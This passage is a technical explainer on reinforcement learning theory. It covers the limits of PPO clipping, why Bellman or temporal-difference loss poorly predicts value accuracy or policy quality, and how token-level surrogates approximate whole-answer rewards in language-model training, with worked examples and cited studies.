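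*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for training language models with verifiable rewards and treats a complete answer as one action. The only state is then the prompt, which the policy can't influence, so the mismatch between states disappears. With exact advantages, the surrogate therefore gives the exact change in J and needs no penalty. In practice, the ratio for a whole answer is too noisy, so most software uses token-level surrogates, which a later section covers.

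### What PPO's clipping does

TRPO is fairly complicated to implement. PPO replaces its limit with a change to the surrogate that any standard optimiser can handle. For each recorded action with importance ratio r and estimated advantage A, PPO maximises

min( r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The width of 0.2 is a common setting, not a fixed part of the method. The table gives the objective for advantages of +1 and −1.

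| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pushes it up |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Pushes it up |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Pushes it down |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | Pushes it down |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | None |

A good action stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 20 per cent likelier than before, and a bad action stops once it is more than 20 per cent less likely. If the policy has moved the wrong way, taking the minimum keeps the gradient however large the change, so later steps can correct the mistake.

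Clipping helps in the two-room example. With exact advantages, it lowers the surrogate for the policy that always drives and always switches off from 3.24 to 0.99. That is below the old policy's score of 1.26, so PPO would not move to that policy. When the single number x controls both rooms, the clipped surrogate is highest at x = 0.12, where the return is 1.30. PPO would stop there and collect new data.

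However, the value of 0.99 is still above the true return of 0. Schulman and colleagues describe PPO's objective as a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, but it is not a lower bound on J because it still uses the old policy's state visits.

Clipping also does not keep the policy close to the old one. All the ratios equal 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, however large it is. Once a good action's ratio has passed 1.2, its term has zero gradient and so does not pull the ratio back. Gradients from other actions can push the ratio further, because they change the same network parameters. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region (a region that the update cannot leave) and that the policy can move arbitrarily far.

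Even if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance in a state could reach 0.1. With a discount of 0.99, that is about 20 times the largest distance at which the TRPO bound could guarantee any gain. The ratios are also computed only for the recorded actions, while the bound requires a limit on the distance in every state.

*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* also cites mirror learning, a different theory that guarantees steady improvement with clipping. That guarantee applies to an idealised algorithm that solves each update exactly, whereas PPO takes a few noisy gradient steps on a finite batch.

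The experimental case for clipping is stronger. Schulman and colleagues tested versions of the surrogate on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because the score on one task was far below that of the random policy. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average of 0.82, and versions with a KL penalty averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. These tasks clearly required some limit on the update, but 21 runs per version is a small sample for ranking the clipped and penalised versions.

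### What Ilyas and colleagues measured

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested whether the surrogate and its gradient behave as the theory suggests during real training. They trained TRPO and PPO agents to control a simulated humanoid, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Each policy was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each update used 2,048 state-action pairs (a situation and the action the agent took in it), which was typical at the time.

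In the first test, the researchers froze the policy at several points in training and computed the gradient repeatedly from separate batches. For the humanoid, they also computed a reference gradient from ten million pairs. They compared the gradients' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and negative for opposing ones.

At 2,048 pairs, the estimates agreed poorly with each other and with the reference. Agreement was worse on the humanoid, the hardest task, and declined as training went on. In some cases the similarity to the reference was zero or negative. Much larger batches recovered the reference direction, so the problem at this stage was too little data.

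The second test concerned the value network, which estimates returns so that the algorithm can calculate advantages. It fitted its training targets well, even on new data, but its predictions on held-out data were about 50 per cent off the true values, for reasons the next section explains. Using it as a baseline still helped, since agents without one earned almost ten times less reward. A baseline fitted to five million pairs from the current policy reduced the noise in the gradient much more than the network did.

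The third test compared the surrogate with the return directly. The researchers moved the policy's parameters along the direction of the actual update and along a random direction. At each point they calculated the surrogate, and they estimated the true reward from a million pairs. Early in training, the surrogate and the reward rose together for both algorithms. Later, with the usual batch size, moving in a direction that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward.

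The two algorithms differed when the researchers increased the amount of data by several orders of magnitude:

- For TRPO, the surrogate then matched the reward much more closely. Most of the mismatch at the usual batch size therefore came from noise in the estimates.
- For PPO, the researchers consistently found points late in training where the update still lowered the reward. More data did not fix the mismatch, so they concluded that the surrogate might be a poor proxy even with accurate estimates.

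The PPO result is the more serious problem for the claim that a better surrogate means a better return. It doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees that surrogate and return agree only near the old policy, because PPO made ten passes over each batch with no hard limit on how far the policy could move. The TRPO runs did have a limit, but the researchers set it between 0.04 and 0.13, well above the 0.01 used in the original TRPO experiments.

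Ilyas and colleagues report that the agents kept improving despite the poor gradients. The agents were also nowhere near the maximum reward, so the poor gradients weren't simply a sign that there was nothing left to learn. For a small step, the expected gain is proportional to the cosine similarity with the true gradient, so an average similarity of 0.1 gives a tenth of the gain of a perfect direction with the same step length. A million steps of experience allow 488 updates, and many weak improvements can outweigh a fair number of harmful updates. The study is therefore good evidence that a rise in the surrogate on one update is a poor indicator of the return, but weak evidence that the method as a whole fails.

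### Later studies of reward and loss surfaces

*Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry et al., 2022) mapped how the true return changes with the policy's parameters in 27 standard tasks. Along gradients estimated from a million steps, most of the popular tasks had "cliffs", places where the return holds steady or rises briefly and then drops sharply. The size of each policy update therefore needs to be limited even when the gradient is accurate.

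They then tested whether cliffs affect training. They picked 12 saved policies next to cliffs and 12 away from them, trained each for 2,048 steps, and measured the return over 1,000 episodes before and after. They compared PPO with A2C, an older method that makes one update per batch and has no clipping. Across eight combinations of settings, A2C's return fell by between 0.3 and 8.5 per cent next to cliffs. Away from cliffs, it rose by up to 4.4 per cent, except in one combination where it fell slightly.

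PPO's average change in return was between −0.2 and +0.1 per cent next to cliffs, which Sullivan and colleagues take as evidence that it avoids them. But PPO also gained no more than 0.4 per cent away from cliffs. Very small steps would avoid cliffs in any direction, so the experiment can't show whether PPO chooses better directions or just takes smaller steps. Sullivan and colleagues leave the cause open, and note earlier evidence that much of PPO's advantage comes from its settings and implementation details.

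In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) plotted the return and PPO's loss side by side on several robot-control tasks. They evaluated a 31 by 31 grid of policies around a trained one, with 200,000 samples for each, and reported a "striking discrepancy" between the two surfaces. They regard this as support for Ilyas and colleagues. The support is weaker than it sounds because the plots use random directions instead of the update direction and extend well away from the trained policy, where nobody has claimed that the surrogate is accurate.

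At 20 points in training, they compared the usual gradient estimates, from 64 samples, with a reference estimate from ten million. On a task in which an arm reaches for a target, the versions that learned better had less accurate gradient estimates. In a separate test, using 100,000 samples per estimate did not reliably improve learning. A noisy gradient can help an agent escape a poor local optimum, and an agent close to a good policy has a small true gradient that is hard to estimate. Gradient accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent is learning.

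Nobody appears to have directly replicated Ilyas and colleagues' measurements in 2025 or 2026. All three studies used small networks that controlled simulated robots or played games, and none covered language models. It is unclear how far their findings apply to a large pretrained model, which starts from a competent policy and usually changes much less during training.

### When policy gradients provably converge

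Most convergence proofs show that the gradient of J eventually becomes small, without requiring every step to improve the return. The policy then approaches a stationary point, where no small change in the parameters would noticeably raise the return. These proofs typically assume bounded rewards, action probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters, and small enough steps.

A stationary point is not necessarily a good policy. Proving convergence to the best policy requires more structure. The standard case is a table with separate parameters for each state, which the softmax function turns into action probabilities. If the gradients are exact and the starting distribution covers all the states, researchers can prove that any policy far from the optimum has a nonzero gradient. This argument doesn't generally apply to neural networks, because they share parameters between states.

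The surrogate adds its own error, which Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) show how to control in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*. They treat PPO as ordinary gradient ascent that reuses its data. The first step after each new batch follows the true gradient of J, and later steps on that batch use a surrogate gradient whose error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the old parameters. In the two-room example with the shared number x, the unclipped surrogate has a constant slope of 2.2 and the return has a slope of 3 − 8x, so the error is exactly 8 times the distance between x and its old value, 0.1.

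For exact gradients, they prove that after N batches with K steps of size η on each, the smallest squared gradient of J so far is at most

2Δ / (ηNK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G² / 6

where Δ is the initial distance from the best achievable return, R is the rate at which the surrogate's error grows, and G is a constant that limits the size of the surrogate gradient. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second comes from reusing data and doesn't shrink with more batches, but it is zero when K is 1 and falls with the square of the step size. Reuse is therefore safe if the steps are small enough, and it saves the cost of collecting new data. A second theorem covers gradients estimated from samples.

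The proofs assume finitely many states and actions and advantage estimates with limited error. They also use a simpler form of clipping, which drops a term whenever its ratio leaves the allowed range, even when the policy has moved the wrong way. The result concerns stationary points, so it doesn't guarantee a good final policy.

Methods that guarantee improvement at each step lose that guarantee when they use approximation. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) explains that policy iteration improves steadily when it stores an exact value for every state, but errors in approximate values can make it oscillate or diverge, even with unlimited data. It adds that Kakade and Langford's mixing method has lacked a version that keeps its guarantee with function approximators such as neural networks.

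Convergence can also take too long to be useful. Kakade and Langford give an example with two states and a table of softmax parameters, where the initial policy spends 80 per cent of its time in the first state. Learning in the first state makes the agent stay there, so it has less chance to learn in the second. Even with exact gradients, the time spent in the second state falls as low as one step in ten million, and the average reward stalls at 1 for millions of units of training time. An agent learning from samples would have to visit the second state to discover that it could do better.

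## Does a low value-function loss mean accurate values or good actions?

A low value-function loss guarantees neither accurate values nor good actions. Most algorithms train a value function to be consistent from one step to the next, and estimates can be consistent with each other while all being wrong. Even accurate estimates lead to good actions only if they rank the actions correctly. This matters for PPO, which uses a value network to calculate advantages, and even more for the deep Q-network, which has no separate policy and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

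### Bellman error and value error

An action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The value error, Δ, is the estimate minus the true value. A learner can rarely measure this error, because finding the true value means running the policy many times from the same state.

Learners therefore rely on the Bellman equation, which all true values satisfy: an action's value equals its average reward plus the discounted value of the next step. The Bellman error, ε, is the amount by which an estimate violates this equation:

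ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, so is the value error. The same estimate therefore minimizes both errors, but we can infer little from this about estimates with nonzero error.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, derive the exact relation. Let Qπ stand for the true values, so that each estimate is Qπ + Δ. Substituting this into the definition gives

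ε(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) + Δ(s, a) − average of [ r + γ · Qπ(s′, a′) + γ · Δ(s′, a′) ]

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so the reward and both Qπ terms cancel:

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ · average of Δ(s′, a′)

The Bellman error is therefore the value error minus the discounted value error of the next step. If an estimate is too high at both steps, the subtraction cancels most of the error. The table compares two estimates with a discount of 0.99, assuming each action has only one possible next step.

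| Estimate | Size of value error | Mean absolute Bellman error | Mean squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 too high everywhere | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 too high or 1 too low, at random | 1 | 1 | 1.98 |

In the first row, every Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. In the second, its size is 0.01 when two successive value errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they have opposite signs. Training usually minimises the squared Bellman error, which favours the first estimate even though its value errors are a hundred times larger.

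The value error at any step is also the discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the policy's future path, averaged over possible paths. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Bellman error of +1 at every step adds up to a value error of 100, while errors of mixed sign mostly offset each other. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when the absolute Bellman error averages 1 over the states the policy visits, the value estimates can be off by an average of anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

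### What missing data allows

With incomplete data, even a Bellman error of exactly zero does not guarantee accurate values. For example, in a task with two states where every reward is 0, every true value is also 0. Suppose the data contains only one step, from the first state to the second, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the learner estimates 99 for the first state and 100 for the second, the Bellman error on that step is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. The error is also zero for any other pair of estimates in which the first is 0.99 times the second.

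The Bellman error can also be large when the estimated values of the recorded states are accurate. For example, estimates of 0 and −100 give a Bellman error of 99, although the value of the only recorded state is exactly right.

This problem arises whenever the policy would later reach a state and action missing from the data. Logs from a different policy nearly always have such gaps. For example, a robot's actions are continuous quantities such as joint torques, so one policy's log will almost never contain the exact action another policy would choose.

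### Three ways to estimate the same values

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They took expert policies for five simulated robots and trained networks to estimate the policies' values in three ways:

- **Bellman residual minimisation** directly lowers the squared Bellman error, adjusting the estimates for both the current step and the next one.
- **Fitted Q-evaluation** takes the next step's estimate from a frozen copy of the network and adjusts only the current step's estimate. It refreshes the copy at intervals.
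- **Monte Carlo regression** fits the network to the returns that followed each action, without using the Bellman equation.

The expert generated the on-policy data, and noisy versions of the expert generated the off-policy data. At a noise level of 0.1, for example, the robot took a completely random action 10 per cent of the time and a slightly altered version of the expert's action the rest of the time. Monte Carlo regression used only the expert's data, because returns from a noisy policy measure that policy's values rather than the expert's.

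The table gives results for three of the robots. Bellman errors are squared and in raw units. Value errors are absolute errors divided by the average true value, so 0.03 means 3 per cent of that average.

| Robot and data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, on-policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
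| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper, on-policy | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Hopper, noise 0.1 | 3.50 | 0.47 | 17.56 | 0.03 |
| Hopper, noise 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Humanoid, on-policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

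On the expert's own data, fitted Q-evaluation and residual minimisation were both fairly accurate for all five robots. On off-policy data, fitted Q-evaluation had higher Bellman error but lower value error than residual minimisation in all 25 combinations of robot and noise level. For the Humanoid, residual minimisation's Bellman error fell from 1.11 on the expert's data to 0.07 on the noisiest data, while its value error rose from 6 to 63 per cent.

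To rule out missing data as the only cause, Fujimoto and colleagues also trained on a single expert run of 1,000 steps, which contained every step that mattered. On HalfCheetah, residual minimisation had an average absolute Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39, in raw units. Fitted Q-evaluation had errors of 0.76 and 8.89, and Monte Carlo regression had errors of 2.76 and 2.75. The lower a method's Bellman error, the higher its value error. On two other robots, however, Monte Carlo regression had the lowest error of both kinds. A low Bellman error is therefore not a bad sign, but it is of little use for comparing the accuracy of estimates from different methods.

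Bellman error is a better guide to accuracy when the value functions being compared come from the same method. Among 60 value functions trained by residual minimisation for each robot, the correlation between Bellman error and value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 on the expert's data. But on data with a noise level of 0.1, the correlation was negative for all five robots, so value functions with a lower Bellman error tended to be less accurate.

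These simulators are deterministic and all the policies were experts, but the finding extends beyond robotics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports reproducing the critique in a model of capital investment, where the true value of every feasible choice is known.

### Why a higher Bellman error can go with better values

The off-policy data does not include the action that the expert would take next. Residual minimisation can lower the loss by changing the estimate for that missing action until both sides of the Bellman equation agree. Nothing in the data contradicts the new estimate, as with the estimates of 99 and 100 in the two-state task.

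Fitted Q-evaluation freezes the next step's estimate while the network trains, so it can't do this. Each round moves the current estimate towards the reward plus the discounted frozen estimate. If a round could match this target exactly for every state and action, it would multiply the largest value error by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, halving the error could take about 69 rounds.

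When the data has gaps, this works only if the network estimates the values of the missing actions well enough. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a round of training reduces the largest value error on the data if γ times the largest average error in the next-step estimates is smaller than the largest error in the current estimates. A network can often meet this condition when the missing action resembles a recorded one. But it has to generalise well during training, whereas an image classifier needs to do so only afterwards.

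The high Bellman error of fitted Q-evaluation doesn't necessarily mean its value estimates are inaccurate. Its remaining value errors vary more from one step to the next, so they don't cancel in the Bellman error. The value errors from residual minimisation formed long stretches with the same sign, which produce a small Bellman error even when they are large.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that the loss used in fitted Q-evaluation had almost the same correlation with value error as the Bellman error did. A low loss is therefore no better a sign of accurate values than a low Bellman error. The method's advantage comes from its updates.

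### Learning towards a moving target

Fitted Q-evaluation and the deep Q-network are temporal-difference learning methods. They move an estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. They treat this target as a constant during each update, but it changes as the estimates change.

Suppose the cleaning robot always drives to the kitchen and sweeps there for 4 points, with no discount. Both rooms are then worth 4. If both estimates start at 0, the kitchen's target is 4 and its squared loss is 16. The hall's target is the kitchen's estimate, which is 0, so the hall's loss is 0.

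Setting each estimate to its target changes the kitchen's to 4, which is correct, and leaves the hall's at 0. The kitchen's improved estimate raises the hall's target to 4, so the hall's loss rises from 0 to 16 even though the hall's estimate is no worse than before.

No fixed loss would produce these updates, because they fail the calculus test that Nota and Thomas applied to policy gradients. The test requires the hall's update to change with the kitchen's estimate at the same rate as the kitchen's update changes with the hall's estimate. The hall's update is the kitchen's estimate minus the hall's, so the first rate is 1. The kitchen's update is 4 minus the kitchen's estimate, so the second rate is 0. The method still finds the right values here in two rounds.

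When states share parameters, fitted Q-evaluation can move further from the right values even as it brings its loss to 0 in every round. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and estimates a value of w for one state and 2w for the next. All rewards are 0, so the right w is 0, and the data contains only the step between these two states. Starting from w = 1 with a discount factor of 0.99, the first round computes a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 for the first state. It then sets w to 1.98, which matches the target exactly and makes the loss 0. Later rounds also fit their targets exactly, but w rises to 3.92, then 7.76, and grows without limit.

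Residual minimisation gives the right answer in this case, because its loss is (w − 1.98w)², or about 0.96w², which is lowest at w = 0. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) introduces residual minimisation because it attributes such divergence partly to the repeated updates of fitted-Q methods. A fixed loss is therefore an advantage, even though the method without one did better in the robot experiments.

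In a deep Q-network, the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate, where the estimates come from a periodically refreshed copy of the network. The loss can fall between refreshes and jump after one. The policy also changes during training, which changes the data.

The loss also depends on the size of the values. A 5 per cent error on a value of 1 gives a squared loss of 0.0025, while the same relative error on a value of 100 gives 25. An agent's loss can therefore rise as it learns to earn more reward. An agent that has never found a reward can have a loss of zero by predicting 0 for everything.

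*NormGym* (2026) trains Q-learning agents to test how well they learn social norms, and measures the loss on the same recorded steps throughout training. The targets for those steps still change, because they are computed from a copy of the network that is updated during training. *NormGym* therefore recommends reading the loss alongside the size of the predicted values, and treats tests of behaviour as more direct evidence about the policy.

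The value networks that Ilyas and colleagues examined fitted their training targets but not the true values. Moving targets also explain this, because the targets came partly from the networks' own earlier estimates.

### From accurate values to good actions

Suppose two actions have true values of 10 and 9. A learner that estimates them as 110 and 109 has a mean squared error of 10,000, but it still picks the better action. A learner that estimates them as 9.4 and 9.6 has a mean squared error of only 0.36, but it picks the worse action and gets 1 point less.

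A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so errors affect its choice only when they differ between actions in the same state. When the true values of two actions are close, overestimating the worse one and underestimating the better one can make the policy choose the worse one.

A classical bound limits the damage. Let Q* be the true action values under the best possible policy, and suppose every estimate is within e of them. Then, in any state,

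Q*(best action) ≤ Q(best action) + e ≤ Q(chosen action) + e ≤ Q*(chosen action) + 2e

The middle step holds because the greedy policy chooses the action with the highest estimate. Each choice therefore loses at most 2e in value. In the second example above, e is 0.6, so the limit is 1.2, and the actual loss in value is 1.

For a task with many steps, the performance difference lemma from the previous section gives the total. Measured against the best policy, each greedy action has an advantage of at least −2e, and the discounted sum of these advantages is the difference in return:

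J(best policy) − J(greedy policy) ≤ 2e / (1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.99, the greedy policy can lose up to 200 times the largest value error. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point requires every estimate to be within 0.005 of the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues cite Williams and Baird (1993) and Singh and Yee (1994) among the early work on such bounds.

The bound depends on the largest error anywhere, but training minimises an average over the data. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 recorded actions are the same action, worth 10, and the learner estimates its value correctly. The remaining action is worth 0, but the learner estimates it at 11. The mean squared value error is only 0.121, yet the greedy policy always picks the worthless action. Taking the highest estimate tends to select actions whose values the learner has overestimated.

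The estimates must also be of the best policy's values, because even perfectly accurate values for a poor policy can mislead. For example, driving to the kitchen looked like a mistake because the cleaning robot seldom swept there.

For choosing actions, a low Bellman error can be more useful than a low value error. Suppose the Bellman error, calculated with the greedy action at the next step, is at most ε everywhere. The estimates are then within ε/(1 − γ) of both the best policy's values and the greedy policy's values, so by the same reasoning as before, the greedy policy's loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For an estimate that is 100 too high everywhere, this limit is 200 points, while the limit from the value error is 20,000. The actual loss is 0. But this guarantee again requires a small error for every state and action. Fujimoto and colleagues report that Geist and colleagues (2017) found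 the Bellman error informative for improving a policy only when the data matched what the best policy would do.

### Choosing a value function by its loss

These problems matter in practice when developers train several value functions on a fixed log and must choose one. In supervised learning, they would choose the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. The nearest equivalent for value functions is the squared temporal-difference error, which compares each estimate with a target computed from a single recorded step.

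When outcomes involve chance, wrong values can have a lower loss under this criterion than the true ones. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a reward of 10 or a state with a reward of 0. With no discount, the true values are 5 for the action and 10 and 0 for the two states. They give a squared error of 25 on the first step and 0 on the second, an average of 12.5. If the states are instead wrongly valued at 7.5 and 2.5, the squared error is 6.25 on each step, so the loss is lower even with unlimited data.

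*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) writes the squared temporal-difference error as the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. The variance depends on the value function, so the criterion favours estimates that assign similar values to different outcomes. Estimating the squared Bellman error without this bias generally requires two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, but a log of real events usually contains only one. This is called the double-sampling problem.

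Their method multiplies each temporal-difference error by the difference between two candidate value functions, instead of squaring it, and averages over the data so that chance outcomes cancel. In the example, the true values score 0 against the wrong ones, while the wrong values score 3.125 because their errors on the second step line up with their differences from the true values. The method subtracts a penalty, takes each candidate's worst score against any rival and chooses the candidate whose worst score is lowest. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) also replaces the squared Bellman error with weighted averages, partly to avoid double sampling.

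Van der Laan and colleagues compared their method with squared temporal-difference error and with LSTD-Tournament, an earlier method that multiplies the errors by the candidates themselves. The table shows the average error in the policy's estimated return. It uses the version of their method that doesn't reweight the data and the better of two versions of LSTD-Tournament.

| Test | Squared temporal-difference error | Pairwise differences | LSTD-Tournament |
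|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 15 candidates | 6.75 | 1.78 | 2.46 |
| Hopper, poor data coverage | 12.02 | 5.26 | 6.50 |
| Hopper, 5 candidates | 2.56 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| Four robot tasks, 60 candidates | 0.733 | 0.599 | 0.587 |

Squared temporal-difference error did worst in every test. The errors in the last row are measured relative to the gap between the best and worst reference policies in each task, and even the best method was off by more than half that gap. Errors this large could easily put two policies in the wrong order.

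*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced LSTD-Tournament, a criterion for choosing among candidate value functions, and tested it on Hopper simulators with varying gravity and noise. Some rival criteria did better in particular simulators but failed badly in others. The paper distinguishes choosing a value function, which these tests measure, from choosing a policy. Developers usually care more about the policy, and one way to choose it is to estimate each candidate's return and take the highest. But the methods that estimate returns also have settings that need tuning, which is the problem Liu and colleagues set out to solve.

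Choosing a policy directly by its value loss is harder to justify, since the loss can be low when the value function accurately estimates the value of a bad policy. Fujimoto and colleagues cite three studies from 2019 to 2021 in which temporal-difference error corresponded poorly to policy performance.

### Losses that suit decisions better

The choice of loss still matters when the targets are correct. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) studies one-step tasks, in which the target is the observed reward. It shows that a greedy policy falls short of the best expected reward by at most the mean absolute error on the best actions plus the mean absolute error on the actions it chooses. The root mean squared error also gives a bound, but a looser one, because it is never smaller than the mean absolute error and gives more weight to rare large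 errors.

Training directly on absolute error doesn't work, because it fits the median return instead of the mean. An action that gives a reward of 10 with 40 per cent probability and 0 otherwise has a mean of 4 but a median of 0. A learner that compares medians would instead choose an action that always gives a reward of 1, even though its mean is lower.

Ayoub and colleagues instead recommend the log loss, the cross-entropy used in classification, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the mean, and they prove that it tightly controls the absolute error when the best policy gets close to the maximum reward.

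We can work through the case in their proof with 100 samples. Of these, 99 come from a common situation where the reward is always 0.995. The last comes from a rare situation where the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in this sample it was 0. The learner must choose between the true values (0.995 and 0.5) and a false pair (0.962 and 0).

| Value function | Total squared loss | Total log loss, minus a shared constant |
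|---|---|---|
| True: 0.995 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| False: 0.962 and 0 | 0.11 | 2.35 |

Squared loss selects the false pair because of one unlucky sample, while log loss selects the true pair because it penalises small errors more heavily near 0 and 1, where rewards vary less. In cases like this, with n samples, squared loss can have a mean absolute error of about 1/√n, compared with about 1/n for log loss. Log loss has less of an advantage when even the best policy earns well below the maximum reward.

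In the paper's small experiment, a learner had to balance a simulated pendulum for 3,000 steps, using data from random behaviour that typically failed after six steps. With a simple set of features, learners trained on 45 datasets failed less often using log loss, or a version of it with several categories, than using squared loss. With a richer set, all three losses performed similarly, although learners using log loss learned fastest.

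*Start Classifying* (2026) describes a related approach for value networks that help to train language models. The network divides the range of possible returns into bins and assigns a probability to each. Its value estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. In one version, training spreads each target over neighbouring bins with a bell curve and minimises cross-entropy.

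*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same loss for an algorithm that learns from value gradients. It cites earlier research that explains the benefit of cross-entropy by its more stable gradients and its independence from the scale of the values. Both properties would make a moving target easier to follow, but they don't make the target correct, so a network that learns from its own estimates can still reach a low cross-entropy with inaccurate values.

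## Does optimising each token optimise the reward for the whole answer?

Optimising each token optimises the reward for the whole answer if the answers come from the exact policy being trained. The token-level loss then has the same gradient as the expected reward. In practice, the answers often come from slightly older parameters and from different software than the training uses, so the two gradients match only approximately. The error grows with the length of the answer and can make the reward collapse during training, even though the reward function is unchanged.

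### From one reward to a thousand tokens

A language model usually gets one score for a complete answer, but its loss is a sum over tokens. This causes no error with fresh data, because REINFORCE weights every token by the reward for the whole answer. Tokens that didn't affect the score get this weight too, but that only adds noise that averages out over many answers.

Reusing data makes the objective harder to handle. Let μ be the policy that wrote the answers, π the policy in training, and R the reward for an answer y to a prompt x. Reweighting the old answers gives the exact objective:

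J(π) = average over answers from μ of [ π(y | x) / μ(y | x) · R ]

The ratio for the whole answer is the product of its token ratios, r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T, where T is the number of tokens. This product is usually too noisy to use, so the token-level surrogate replaces it with a sum:

L(π) = average over answers from μ of [ (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) · R ]

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, explain when this replacement is justified. They write each ratio as 1 + δ, where δ is small, and multiply out:

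(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … (1 + δ_T) = 1 + Σ δ_t + products of two or more δs

If the products of δs are small enough to ignore, the ratio for the answer is about 1 + Σ δ_t. This differs from the sum of the token ratios by T − 1, which doesn't depend on the policy's parameters and so doesn't affect the gradient. The surrogate's gradient is therefore approximately equal to J's, and exactly equal when every ratio is 1.

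In the cleaning robot example, the coin-flipper collected the log, and the new robot drives with probability 0.8 and sweeps the kitchen with probability 0.9. The run that earns 4 points has ratios of 1.6 and 1.8. Their product is 2.88, but the first-order value is 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4. Reweighting the log with first-order values gives 2.6, the same as the TRPO surrogate, whereas the true J is 3.08. In a language model, the ignored products reflect how changing early tokens changes the text that later tokens continue.

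### How the error grows with length

The table compares the exact ratio for an answer with its first-order value when every token has the same ratio.

| Ratio for every token | Tokens in the answer | Exact ratio | First-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 100 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 1.001 | 1,000 | 2.72 | 2 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 2.70 | 2 |
| 1.01 | 1,000 | about 21,000 | 11 |

The gradients differ even more. The exact gradient multiplies each token's term by the ratio for the whole answer (2.72 in the second row), while the surrogate's gradient multiplies it only by the token's own ratio (1.001).

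Changes in opposite directions largely cancel. If half of 1,000 tokens have a ratio of 1.01 and the other half have 0.99, the exact ratio for the whole answer is 0.95 and the first-order approximation is 1. However, an update tends to push all the tokens of a well-rewarded answer in the same direction, and the approximation is worst in that case.

An answer of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of δs, and the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the classical bounds on the surrogate's error also grow as the square of the length, which makes them too loose to be useful for long answers. All such bounds depend on the largest difference between the two policies at any token. PPO's clipping can't control this difference because it treats each token separately, so the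 paper's method discards whole answers in which the difference exceeds a limit.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that early tokens contribute more to the error because more text follows them. Its method therefore accounts for each token's position and also limits the total change accumulated so far in the answer.

### Stale data and mismatched software

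The ratios differ from 1 for two reasons, which Zheng and colleagues separate by splitting each token's ratio into two factors:

π_new / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_new / π_old)

Here π stands for probabilities from the training software, μ stands for probabilities from the inference software that generates the answers, and the subscripts show which parameters are in use.

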